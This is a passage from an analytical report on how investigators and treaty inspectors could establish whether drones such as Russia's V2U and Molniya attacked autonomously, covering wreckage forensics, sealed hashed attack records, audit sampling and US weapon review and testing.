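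The Russian V2U strike drone shows how much an investigator can learn from a list of parts. Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense intelligence publishes data on new Russian strike UAV with AI* (2025) summarises the findings Ukrainian military intelligence published on 9 June 2025. The drone's computer is a Chinese Leetop unit built around a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia module that can run image-recognition software in flight. The examiners also found a single GPS module, a Sony light sensor, a solid-state drive and a rangefinder. A modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator let a pilot fly the drone by video link. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) adds that the drive holds 128 gigabytes and that the rangefinder points downwards.

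So the V2U had the hardware to recognise objects and to find its way without satellites, and a person could also fly it by hand. The parts don't show which of these happened in any particular attack. The intelligence agency wrote that the drone "presumably" compares its camera image with stored photographs of the terrain to navigate. But it stated without hedging that the V2U searches for and selects its own targets, which is harder to infer from hardware. The agency may have read the drone's software, but its announcement, as Interfax-Ukraine reported it, cited no code or test.

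Most of the suspicious parts also have an innocent use. In Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons*, RUSI analysts explain that a low-flying drone can use a laser rangefinder to track the contours of the ground and compare them with a map. According to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, the camera and the Jetson could support autonomous attacks if the Russians had trained the software well, but it was unclear what they had trained it to engage.

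Later evidence is more informative than a chip. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the V2U reportedly runs YOLOv5, a publicly available program that finds and labels objects in an image. The same program could also highlight targets on a pilot's screen, so an investigator would want to see the code that connects the detector to the steering, to learn whether a detection alone can start a dive.

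Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication* reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in military radio, knew of at least three V2Us without a modem and concluded that the drone now attacks autonomously. CSIS reached the same conclusion from drones that Ukraine intercepted in October and November 2025. A pilot can't command a drone that has no receiver, but a person could have loaded the coordinates or a picture of a specific building before launch. CSIS also describes a reconnaissance version that carries extra batteries instead of a warhead and lands by parachute. It could return with its pictures without needing a radio, so investigators need to check that a V2U with no modem was armed.

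The examiner was a party to the war, which matters most for findings that outsiders cannot check. Nvidia can confirm that a module is a Jetson Orin, but nobody outside Ukraine can check a claim about target selection unless Ukraine shares the contents of the drive. Interfax-Ukraine calls the Leetop board an A203, while Long War Journal and CSIS call it an A603. The difference does not affect the question of autonomy, but it is a reminder that outsiders mostly work from summaries.

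### How independent investigators trace components

Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, has a more open procedure. Marketplace's *Can drone whisperers in Ukraine use the supply chain to ground weapons* (2023) describes its investigator Damien Spleeters taking apart a Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone, with a screwdriver and photographing everything inside. Conflict Armament Research says its teams record the date and location of each inspection and interview the forces holding the item. It doesn't base investigations on social media images, because their origin is often hard to verify.

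The investigators then enter the markings on each part into a database called iTrace and ask manufacturers, distributors and governments to identify the buyers. They have documented well over 12,000 components since February 2022, according to *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025). In one Shahed recovered on 22 April 2023, they found a voltage converter that a Chinese company had made between 9 and 15 January. Iran had therefore obtained the part, built it into a drone and supplied the drone for the war in little more than three months. Some markings are misleading, and manufacturers have confirmed that some parts with their brands on them were counterfeit.

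Wreckage is very good evidence of where a weapon came from, but it can't always show how the weapon was used. In November 2022, according to FlightGlobal, an organisation that examined wreckage in Ukraine identified three types of drone as Iranian-made. It also documented two airframes based on the Kh-55, a Russian cruise missile, but could not tell from the remains whether they had carried full explosive payloads or flown as decoys. It is much harder to tell from fragments whether a drone's software was waiting for a human command.

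### How much should an AI chip count?

How strongly an AI chip suggests that a drone attacked autonomously depends on how common such chips are in piloted drones. Suppose investigators examine 1,000 drones and assume that 100 of them attacked autonomously. Suppose also that 95% of the autonomous drones and 40% of the piloted ones contain an AI chip. Then 95 autonomous drones and 360 piloted ones have a chip, so finding one raises the chance that a drone attacked autonomously from 10% to about 21%. The starting numbers are invented, but small changes in them wouldn't change the result much.

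A chip would be in 95 autonomous drones and 360 piloted ones. If investigators find a chip, the chance that the drone was autonomous is 95 out of 455, or about 21%. Only 5 autonomous drones and 540 piloted ones would have no chip, so its absence lowers the chance to 5 out of 545, or about 0.9%. This supports Kallenborn's view that the absence of a chip is the more informative finding. This reasoning wouldn't hold for a weapon like the Harpy, which needs no AI.

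Failing to find a chip is also weaker evidence than knowing the drone never had one. If the explosion destroys or scatters the chip in 30% of cases, investigators would, on average, find no chip from 33.5 of the autonomous drones and 648 of the piloted ones. Finding no chip would then lower the chance that a drone was autonomous only to about 5%.

To combine several findings, an investigator can use the odds form of the same calculation:

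new odds = old odds × (share of autonomous drones with the feature ÷ share of other drones with it)

Once investigators find a chip, the odds that the drone was autonomous are 95 to 360, or a chance of about 21%. Suppose the wreck also has no receiver, and that the same is true of 80% of wrecked autonomous drones but only 5% of other wrecked drones, mostly because the part got lost. The chance then rises to about 81%. But if many of the other drones were programmed to hit a fixed target, perhaps 30% of all the non-autonomous wrecks would have no receiver, and the chance would be only about 41%. Even that may be too high, because a drone without a radio link often needs a capable computer just to navigate. The chip and the missing receiver therefore partly reflect the same design choice, and treating them as independent counts some of the evidence twice.

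People often claim more about a weapon's autonomy than its recovered parts can prove. In Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, the Ukrainian general Vladyslav Klochkov describes an upgraded Shahed containing the Nvidia module as a "digital predator" that picks the most valuable target for itself. Other recovered Shaheds had cameras and radio modems that would let an operator guide them, according to UNITED24 Media. In September 2026, Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* quoted Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to President Zelenskyy, as saying it was "a question of time" before Shaheds used AI to identify targets. Klochkov had apparently treated the module as proof of AI targeting that Beskrestnov still expected to come later.

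### Logs, stored images and code

A drone's memory can reveal far more than its parts. *Drone forensics* (Mistry and Sanghvi, 2021), a guide for police, lists flight routes, take-off points, images and video among the data investigators can recover. A logged command from an operator to attack a particular vehicle would be strong evidence of human control. The absence of such a command would be harder to interpret, since the operator might have chosen the target before take-off.

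The best public example is a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, exploded near a petrol station and killed three people, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the recovered computer modules had no encryption. Ukrainian investigators could therefore read the terrain images stored for navigation and the code specifying which kinds of object to attack. They said the software, trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks, had selected the final aim point itself.

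This is much better evidence than the V2U's parts list because a list of target categories is directly relevant to what the software was looking for. But the investigators examined modules from intact test drones as well as from this attack, and Tom's Hardware doesn't make clear which code came from which. If the code came from a test drone, it shows what the Molniya can do, but establishing what the exploded drone was doing that day would require that drone's own code and settings. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were Jetson Orins, but that doesn't verify the Ukrainian reading of the code.

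The headline of Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, also leaves out that people launched the drone towards the petrol station. If they chose that station and left only the choice of tank to the software, many experts would say that a person selected the target. If they sent the drone in that direction to attack any propane tank it recognised, the machine selected the target. Investigators might be able to tell which happened if the wreck's memory contained the mission settings.

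The three deaths also don't show that the software mistook people for a target. The drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The immediate cause seems to have been a navigation failure, which could also have happened to a drone flying to fixed coordinates.

### Radio silence

Ukrainian air defence officials said the Molniya flew in a group of about six aircraft, none of which emitted any radio signals. A piloted drone normally has to transmit video, so the lack of signals is a reason to suspect autonomy.

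However, a pilot can also control a drone without radio, through a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind it. ISW, an American institute that tracks the war, reported that Russian forces were fitting such cables to Molniya drones by September 2025, and that Russian bloggers claimed ranges of 20 to 40 kilometres. A drone following a programmed route can also be radio-silent. Investigators can check for a cable by looking for a spool in the wreck or fibre along the flight path, so radio recordings are most useful when somebody has also recovered the drone.

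A radio signal doesn't prove that a person was in control either. An autonomous drone might send back video so that a supervisor can watch it, or so that engineers can train the next version on it.

### Reaction speed

Kallenborn suggests that sensors might detect a drone responding faster than a human could. People usually need about a quarter of a second to react to even a simple visual signal, and a video link adds delay. If a lorry emerges from a wood and a drone turns towards it a tenth of a second later, no remote pilot could have seen the lorry and ordered that turn.

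But an operator might have selected the lorry a minute earlier, using another drone's camera, and left the software to follow it. The turn might also have been part of a programmed route, so several fast reactions would be more convincing than one. Observers would need to know when the lorry became visible to the drone, not just when they could see it themselves. Slow reactions prove little, because a drone controlled by software can circle for ten minutes before it attacks.

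A weapon's flight path can also suggest whether AI or a person was steering it. The maker of Russia's Lancet munition credited it with hitting fast-moving Ukrainian sea drones, which suggested that AI was handling the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who watched the footage told CSIS that the manoeuvres looked more like a person's. This is evidence against autonomy, though it rests on expert impressions. Unusual movements can also be errors. In footage from January 2024, described in ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle and then swerved into a pile of debris. Someone who saw only the end of the video might have mistaken the error for a deliberate change of target.

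### Drones that act together

The most striking account of group behaviour comes from Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region. In May 2025, Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us had detected vehicles near a parcel office and people at a market, formed a circle and then dived. He thought coloured markings on their wings helped them recognise one another. CSIS repeats the account and adds that the drones deviated from a planned mission, but it acknowledges that its interpretation of the markings is an inference.

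The V2Us that Ukraine examined that summer still had modems, so remote piloting is a simpler explanation. Seven pilots, or one pilot leading six drones programmed to follow, could have done much the same thing. To know that the drones had abandoned their mission, an investigator would also need the mission plan, which Russia presumably had. Kallenborn's argument that people couldn't control every member of a swarm is convincing for hundreds of drones, but not for seven.

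A better test would be how a group of drones responds to something its planners couldn't have foreseen. CSIS says that when air defences hit one V2U, the others take evasive action and regroup. If sensors recorded this repeatedly, with no radio traffic and no cables, a fixed route would be a poor explanation. The recordings still wouldn't prove that the drones chose their own target, since software can manage a formation on its way to a place a person selected.

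### Intercepted orders

Kallenborn also suggests looking at intercepted conversations about plans to use autonomous weapons, along with an army's training, doctrine and public statements. An order to launch drones with no assigned target and let them attack any fuel tank they find would be better evidence than almost anything in a wreck. A training manual can only make it more plausible that such an order was given.

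Intercepted conversations can mislead because soldiers don't always use technical words precisely. A Lancet operator said in an interview that an AI feature called "Ira" "takes over and does the job" during the final approach. An intelligence service that intercepted only those words might report an autonomous attack, but the operator was describing guidance that he switches on after an attack has begun. Intercepts also tend to come from governments that choose which ones to publish, and soldiers who suspect that someone is listening can lie.

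Public admissions deserve some weight. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as Ukraine's defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. He was well placed to know, and the admission exposes Ukraine to legal criticism. But it also makes Ukraine look technically advanced, and outsiders can't check it without a date, a place and a recovered drone.

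### Getting the evidence out intact

A loitering munition that works properly destroys much of the evidence when it explodes. Kallenborn warns that sophisticated military drones may also have self-destruct functions, or encryption that hampers analysis, though he thinks forensics might still provide useful clues. If a drive is encrypted, investigators could still identify the chip but might learn nothing about the targets. The Zaporizhzhia findings depended on Russia leaving its modules unprotected, and it could easily start protecting them now that the case is public.

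Recovered drones are a biased sample of the drones used. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* describes a Russian drone with automatic terminal guidance that Ukrainians recovered because jamming had brought it down before it locked on to its target. Jamming is much better at stopping drones that depend on a radio link than those that don't. A collection of jammed drones will therefore contain too few fully autonomous ones, while a collection of drones that crashed into buildings might contain too many.

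Custody is especially important for software, because copying new files on to a drive may not leave the traces that swapping a missile's engine probably would. A sceptic would want to know who picked up the drone, where and when, and who had access to it before its memory was copied. Ideally, the people who recovered it would make that copy in front of outside witnesses, record a cryptographic hash and give identical copies to several laboratories. This would reveal any later tampering with the copies, but not whether someone had altered the drive before it was copied.

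Outside investigators also need access to the wreckage. Conflict Armament Research works with the Ukrainian authorities but sees only part of what they recover, and its condition varies widely. JAPCC's *Drone Forensics*, from a NATO-linked air power centre, argues that investigators need to examine the whole system, but the control station normally stays with the attacker. Lack of access also makes it hard for Ukraine to prove what its own drones did on Russian-held ground. Fedorov said Ukraine had recently tested a fully autonomous system against fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea, where Russia would control any wreckage.

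## Can militaries keep records that outsiders can trust?

Even when an enemy recovers a drone, the attacker keeps the control station, which usually holds the best evidence of what the operator saw and did. The attacker could alter that evidence before anyone asks for it. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposed a way to prevent this under a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons but allow remotely controlled ones. Since inspectors can't rule out a hidden autonomous mode in advance, each military would keep a sealed record of every attack and open it if someone questioned whether a person had been in control. Altmann set out a revised version of the proposal in 2024.

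### From the attack to the inquiry

Suppose an operator uses a drone to fire a missile at a lorry. The scheme would then work in five steps:

1. The control station records the video and data on the operator's screen, the commands they give, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. A camera films the operator's hands on the controls. The drone separately records the missile launch.
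2. A device at the control station computes a cryptographic hash of its record and adds the time. A second device on the drone does the same for the drone's record.
3. An international inspectorate collects the hashes, either on visits or through a secure connection. The military keeps the records themselves.
4. Months later, the inspectorate asks for some of the records. It can choose them at random or because somebody doubts that a person made the decision.
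5. The inspectorate hashes each record it receives and compares the result with the hash it already holds.

A cryptographic hash is the kind of short fingerprint that Mittelsteadt suggested for checking a weapon's software between inspections. SHA-256, a common hash function, reduces the 39,808 words of Genesis in the King James Bible to 64 characters. The same text always produces the same string, and in practice nobody can recover the text from the string or find a second text that produces it. Once a military has given the inspectorate a record's hash, it can't replace the record with a more flattering one without the inspectorate noticing.

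The inspectorate can hold thousands of hashes during a war without learning military secrets, because a hash contains no readable information about the attack or what the drone saw. Altmann expects a delay of several months before disclosure, though probably not much more than a year, so that the records no longer matter to the fighting. That timetable seems optimistic for a four-year war, in which an army may still be using the same drones and tactics. The treaty would need to set a deadline, or the military could claim that every record was still sensitive.

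The inspectorate's database would contain the time of each attack, so anyone who stole it would get more than the "strings of gibberish" that Gubrud and Altmann predict. A thief could count the attacks and see when a unit was busiest, which might be useful to an enemy if the hashes arrived quickly.

Short records also need extra protection because their contents, unlike a video's, can be guessed. If a record contained only an operator's number, a target category and a time, an enemy could hash every possible combination until one matched. The military can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it and keeping that number secret until disclosure. It would also need to hash the video, commands and names separately to reveal only some of them, because the inspectorate can't recompute a file's hash without the complete file.

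### How much would an audit catch?

An inspectorate would not have time to examine every record. Suppose a military registers 1,000 attacks, 20 of the records are false, and inspectors draw 100 at random. If their check always recognises a false record, the chance of missing all 20 is

(980/1,000) × (979/999) × … × (881/901) ≈ 0.12

The inspectors therefore have about an 88% chance of drawing at least one false record. With 50 draws the chance falls to about 65%, and with 200 it rises to about 99%. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, use similar arithmetic for chip factories. If inspectors thoroughly tested one chip in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised chips.

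If inspectors recognise a false record only half the time, the chance of exposing at least one of the 20 false records drops from 88% to about 64%. Random sampling is also poor at catching rare cheating. If a military falsified the record of a single embarrassing attack, a sample of 100 would have a 90% chance of missing it. Inspectors therefore also need the power to demand particular records, especially since the attacks a military has most reason to lie about are often already under suspicion.

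Inspectors can't sample an attack that the military never registered. If it carried out 1,050 attacks and registered 1,000, inspectors could read all 1,000 records and learn nothing about the other 50. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon, and would have the recording device on each weapon detect firing automatically. Each record could also contain the hash of the one before, so that deleting an entry would leave a visible break in the chain. But none of this helps if an army secretly uses drones with no recording device.

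Outsiders would have to find such attacks through other evidence, such as wreckage, satellite images or witnesses. They could then ask the military for the record of a strike at that place and time. If they independently documented 60 attacks and found a matching record for every one, the rule of thumb used earlier for drone trials would give 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of similar attacks were missing. That estimate would cover only attacks like the ones they documented. Outsiders are more likely to document an attack on a town than one on a trench, so an army could still leave attacks unregistered in places where few people would see them.

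### False data at the source

A hash can prove that nobody has changed a record since the device sealed it, but the record may have been false to begin with. Software could select a target and fire while a soldier pressed a button on camera to make the decision look human. The military could also feed old footage into the recorder.

The scheme partly protects against the first trick. The control station's time stamp for the command must be earlier than the drone's time stamp for the launch, so the times would be in the wrong order if the drone fired first and the soldier pressed the button afterwards. Just after the attack, the control station also sends its hash and time to the drone, which stores them as evidence that the two were in contact. But the time stamps would still be in the right order if the soldier pressed the button a minute before the launch and let the drone find something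 to attack.

Gubrud and Altmann also suggest making the weapon work only with a personal electronic key. This would show whose key was used, though an officer could lend a key to a colleague. The two physicists concede that it is difficult to prove who gave a command.

Secure hardware could make records harder to forge. A camera might contain a chip that signs each frame with a secret key designed never to leave the chip. The chip could also provide attestation, a signed statement of which software the device is running, for inspectors to compare with the approved version. To forge a record, the military would then need to extract the key or trick the camera, perhaps by pointing it at a screen. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies key extraction as the main security problem for chips that report their own location. An army would have many opportunities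 to attempt key extraction on signing cameras, because it would physically possess thousands of them.

Rival states would also need to trust the devices that compute the hashes. Gubrud and Altmann call these "glass boxes" because everyone could examine their design and software. Inspectors would still have to confirm that each box matched the published design. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) describes this as an open problem even for nuclear inspections. Under New START, inspectors mainly checked that a neutron detector responded to a test source and did little or nothing to look for software tampering. A glass box would probably be harder to check than a neutron detector, since it has to record video, keep accurate time and communicate with a weapon.

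Aarne and Petrie suggest a way for rivals to share a device without trusting each other's components. Two blocs would each build a processor to the same specification, all data would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. An army won't accept a drone that stops working whenever the outputs differ, but a glass box could flag the mismatch instead of locking. Both processors would still need a tamper-resistant case, and Aarne and Petrie warn that physical defences are much harder to verify than software.

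Cross-checking records against outside sensors is less elegant but may work better. The shadows in a drone's video should match the time of day, and the vehicles should be where a satellite photographed them. If the record shows an operator receiving live video by radio, an enemy listening nearby should have detected the signal, as Ukraine would expect to do with a piloted Molniya. Depositing the hash early makes this check much stronger, because the military has to commit to a record before it knows what others recorded. The inspectorate should therefore collect hashes within hours, through the secure connection in Altmann's version. If it only collected them on visits, the military could have weeks to tamper with the box and change the record.

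### A person who only presses the button

An accurate record might show an officer glancing at a screen and approving a strike after three seconds. This would show that a person gave the command, but the research on automation bias suggests that the officer may have been relying on the machine.

Gubrud and Altmann anticipated part of this problem. Under their rules, the commander would have to hold fire without enough information to tell combatants from civilians independently of the machine's assessment. The operator would also have to take an unmistakable action to select the target, if there was any ambiguity, and then another to attack it. A sealed record could help inspectors enforce these rules because it shows what was on the screen and for how long. If the video was too blurred to tell a soldier from a farmer, the officer could not have used it to tell them apart, however long they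 looked.

Inspectors would learn much less from the record about targets that software had recommended days before. It begins just before the operator selects a target, so it would miss the earlier vetting and any mistakes made then. At Minab, where the error was in the target file, a sealed record of the launch might have shown an officer correctly sending a missile to the coordinates in that file. A military could extend the scheme by hashing each version of a target file, along with the name of whoever approved it, and depositing those hashes too. Investigators could then establish what the database contained on the morning of a strike, even if someone corrected it that afternoon.

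### Lost links and captured drones

Jamming can interrupt the exchange between the control station and the drone. If an operator selects a tank and the link fails two seconds before the diving drone hits it, the drone never receives the control station's hash, and the attack looks suspicious even though a person made the decision. The control station could avoid this by sending a hash when the operator selects the target, while the link still works. A drone that lost contact before receiving that hash would have to abandon its attack. Armies that want autonomy because of jamming would dislike that rule, but their objection would be to the ban that the record helps enforce.

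Loitering munitions are a bigger problem because the device on the weapon explodes with it. Altmann proposes that such a weapon send its data to the control station immediately before the attack, and that the station compute both hashes. Having two records is then much less useful, because the attacker's equipment on the ground produces both. Altmann acknowledges that the rules for self-destructing weapons still need work. This gap is serious because most of the disputed weapons in Libya and Ukraine destroy themselves when they attack.

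If a drone comes down intact, the enemy may recover its record. The military could encrypt the record so that it can only be opened with a key kept at headquarters, not on the drone. A captured signing chip is more dangerous, because the enemy might use it to forge records. Each device would therefore need its own signing key, and the military would have to report losses promptly so that inspectors could reject anything signed later. Inspectors would also have to watch for a military falsely reporting devices as lost to hide awkward records.

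A captured drone could sometimes help an investigation. If Ukraine released a record from a captured Russian drone, a sceptic might suspect Ukraine of altering it. But if Russia had already deposited a hash of that record, a match would prove that Ukraine's copy was identical to the one Russia had hashed.

### Refusing to open the record

A military can deposit every hash on time and then refuse to disclose a record. The inspectorate can't reconstruct the record from its hash, and the military could destroy the original. The hash still makes refusal harder to defend, because the military can no longer claim that it never had the record. It also can't substitute a version edited to fit the public evidence.

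Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty could make refusing to show a record a violation in itself, and that inspectors could presume the military was hiding a more substantive violation, as they can in nuclear non-proliferation. That presumption seems fair if the military can show the record to a small group of inspectors in private, but less fair if disclosure would mean publishing the capabilities of a camera still in use. The presumption will have an effect only if other governments are willing to act on it.

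Gubrud and Altmann assumed that states would cooperate because records would refute false accusations and encourage other states to comply. Honest militaries therefore have an incentive to keep records. Turkey could have used one to answer the UN panel's claim about the Kargu-2, if Turkey's version was true and it had access to the Libyan forces' control stations. But the incentive is weakest when a record would incriminate the state, which is when investigators most need the record. States have shown little sign of accepting outside access so far. The December 2025 draft from the CCW GGE on LAWS calls only for effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents.

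### What can data centres teach?

Most recent research on verifying AI agreements concerns data centres, but one of its distinctions is useful here. Baker and colleagues separate checking that declared activities are honest from checking that there are no undeclared ones. In the audit, the first check is aimed at false records and the second at unregistered attacks. The second is easier in data centres because inspectors can count the chips and ask what each was doing.

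| Method | In a data centre | In a munition |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting for chips and their working hours | Could show that too little computing remains for a secret training run | One cheap chip is enough for a violation |
| Network taps and power sensors | Record traffic between chips and the electricity they use | A single onboard chip may exchange no data with others, and armies lose drones in huge numbers |
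| Re-running declared work | A trusted facility repeats part of the work and compares the results | Possible with recorded sensor data, if the military also provides the software |
| Chips that attest to their software | Basic versions exist, but may not withstand a determined state | Possible, but an army could replace the chip in wartime |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Need little new technology | Need little new technology |

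Re-running is the most interesting of these for a disputed attack. If the sealed record included the drone's sensor data and a hash of its software, inspectors could feed the data back into the software and see whether it would have marked the lorry as a target. Small differences between runs might complicate the comparison. A match would help establish whether the software made a mistake, but not whether a person accepted the suggestion or the drone acted alone. The military would also have to let inspectors run its target-recognition software, perhaps in a sealed facility where they could see the result but not the code.

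Much of the technology isn't ready even for data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the mechanisms most needed for treaties, such as meters inside chips and hardware off-switches, are still in research and development. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers only AI accelerators, the specialised chips used for large AI workloads. It leaves for later research consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors, which are more relevant to small drones.

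Aarne and Petrie are unusual in considering drones directly. They suggest that secure chips might let states prove to each other that their drones require a human in the loop. If the chip only verified this, a military could stop verifying at any time, though rivals would notice and could do the same. A chip that blocked the drone from firing without human approval would offer a stronger guarantee, but Aarne and Petrie call this idea "still quite speculative". They don't know how to turn such a rule into something a chip can check, or how to stop an army from swapping the chip for an unrestricted one once a war begins. They note that a chip could not easily detect whether it was controlling a drone at all, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs.

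### Has any military tested this?

No military appears to have publicly tested sealed attack records that outsiders could check. The US Army has tested a related technology, blockchain, for its own commanders. A blockchain is a shared ledger that uses hashes to link each entry to the one before, which makes later changes easy to detect. *Army engineers examine cyber defense technologies* (Douglas, 2020) reports that Army engineers set out in 2020 to learn whether blockchain records would work over battlefield radios.

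AFCEA's *Army Tests Blockchain-Related Information Assurance Solution* describes a second trial, which the engineers ran in May 2021. The software tracked messages such as GPS positions and requests for artillery fire, so that a commander could tell whether an enemy or an insider had altered them. A team of friendly hackers tried to break it. The engineers said unreliable connections were a main challenge, since a unit that has lost its link can't add entries to a shared ledger. They were looking at ways to store data during an outage and merge it later without losing proof of where it came from. Jamming would create the same problem for Altmann's scheme.

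These trials suggest that armies see some value in records that nobody can secretly change. But the Army wanted to protect its messages from enemies and insiders, while an inspectorate would need records protected from the Army itself. Other tests are less relevant to inspection. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the Army has tried a blockchain for tracking military aid, and ARY News' *NASA tests blockchain technology to secure drone flight data* (2026) describes a civilian test of protecting a drone's flight data from manipulation.

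Altmann argues that the technical step is small, because armed forces already routinely record their remote attacks and would only need to add hashing software and glass boxes. This is plausible for a large drone with a permanent control station, but much less so for an operator in a cellar with a headset and a box of disposable drones. That operator would need a camera pointed at their hands and a tamper-resistant device that could survive the front line. The extra cost could be a large share of a cheap drone's price, even if it is trivial for an expensive one.

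Altmann accepts that the scheme needs development and that researchers have yet to study cheating systematically. He recommends starting with simulations and then having states test hardware together, as Britain and Norway did when they practised verifying the dismantlement of nuclear warheads. He also suggests that states could use the records voluntarily before any treaty exists, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes. Two friendly armies could begin with a test at a training range. One would register 1,000 mock attacks, falsify 20 of the records and leave a few other attacks unregistered, and the other would try to find the false records and the missing attacks.

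## What do governments check before and after they field a weapon?

Until militaries keep records that outsiders can trust, most checks on a weapon will happen inside the government that buys it. Suppose the US Army wants a loitering munition that searches an area for tanks and attacks any it finds. Lawyers would check whether the weapon is lawful, testers would try it out, and senior officials would decide whether soldiers could use it. If it later killed civilians, the military would investigate. Congress receives reports on some of these steps.

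| Step | Who decides | What the public sees | Who outside the chain of command can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review | The armed service buying the weapon, with the Pentagon's general counsel | The rules for reviews, but not normally the reviews | Nobody has a formal role |
| Testing | The service; for some programmes, a test office also judges the results | Until mid-2026, the test office's yearly reports | The test office, which is in the Pentagon but also reports to Congress |
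| Approval | Three senior Pentagon officials | The rules, but not decisions on particular weapons | Nobody has a formal role |
| Investigation of civilian harm | Usually the command that carried out the attack | Whatever the Pentagon releases | Congress, the UN and journalists, mostly without the records |
| Report to Congress | The defence secretary | Whatever the Pentagon or Congress releases | Congress, which can change the law or withhold money |

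### Is the weapon lawful?

The United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 does not bind it and it reviews weapons under its own policy. Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense policy on autonomy in weapons, makes each service responsible for a legal review whenever it buys or modifies such a weapon. The review must cover domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. Lawyers would complete a preliminary review of the tank-hunting munition before formal development and another review before fielding.

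These lawyers depend heavily on the testers, because a lawyer can't say much about the munition's legality without good technical evidence of whether it can distinguish a tank from a tractor.

They may also have little time. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish these reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo in November (Vincent 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Ten days is probably enough to review a gun that fires nets, but it seems short for software that must tell an enemy drone from a friendly one.

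Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires Australia, as a party, to review new weapons but not to publish the results, and Australia, like the United States, doesn't normally publish them. Australia has described its review procedure to other governments at the UN, but its army seems to have published less than the Pentagon about how soldiers should use AI in targeting. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, offers units five draft procedures because formal doctrine doesn't yet include any. A legal duty to review weapons doesn't seem to produce much openness by itself.

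### Why military AI is hard to test

Directive 3000.09 requires evidence that a weapon works "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". This is hard to show because some battlefield conditions are rare and an enemy will change its behaviour once it has seen the weapon.

Suppose the Army runs 1,000 trials of its munition, 20 of them in snow, and the munition never attacks the wrong object. The overall record would look excellent, but at 95% confidence the 20 snow trials alone would only rule out an error rate in snow above about 14%. The testers could run more trials in snow, but they can't test conditions that nobody has thought of.

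An enemy will also look for ways to fool the software. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which eight Marines tried to get past a system trained to recognise Marines. They turned somersaults, crouched beneath a cardboard box or pretended to be a tree, and the system did not detect them. Testers could retrain it to recognise somersaulting Marines, but soldiers whose lives depended on evading it would soon try something else.

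The opposite trick may be more dangerous. In June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risk that an adversary might deliberately cause an American autonomous weapon to hit civilians or friendly troops. He points out that such an incident could lead an ally to close its bases or airspace to US forces (Gallego, 2026). To test for this, someone would have to spend time trying to make the weapon attack the wrong people.

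Software can also report far more confidence than its accuracy justifies. According to Military Times, an Air Force general in 2021 described an experimental targeting AI that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but reported 90% confidence. An officer who trusted that figure would expect 10 mistakes in every 100 identifications, when there would be about 75. The general blamed the training data.

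Even a thorough test's results can go out of date quickly. Under the directive, testers must check that later changes have not weakened a weapon's critical safety features. They must also confirm that the military can rapidly reprogram AI with new data. An army needs to correct mistakes and respond to new decoys, but frequent updates leave less time to test each version. After 3,000 trials without an error, testers could be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 0.1%. If the Army released a new version every fortnight and testers could run only 150 trials on each, then even with no errors they could only be 95% confident that the rate was below about 2%. Results from earlier versions would still be useful if the changes had small effects, but that is hard to predict for a neural network.

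Pentagon guidance that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Development teams must also record which AI models and major datasets they used to write or test software. Those records could help an investigator trace a faulty change, but they wouldn't show which version a particular drone was running.

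### How accurate is Maven?

The most widely quoted accuracy figures for the Maven Smart System come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Military Times, the data showed that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) describes what seem to be the same figures differently, as about 60% for a tank in good weather and 30% in snow. The two descriptions imply different levels of accuracy. If a fifth of the images came from bad conditions, in which Maven scored 30%, an overall average of 60% would mean it scored 67.5% on the rest. A good-weather score of 60% would instead put its overall average at 54%.

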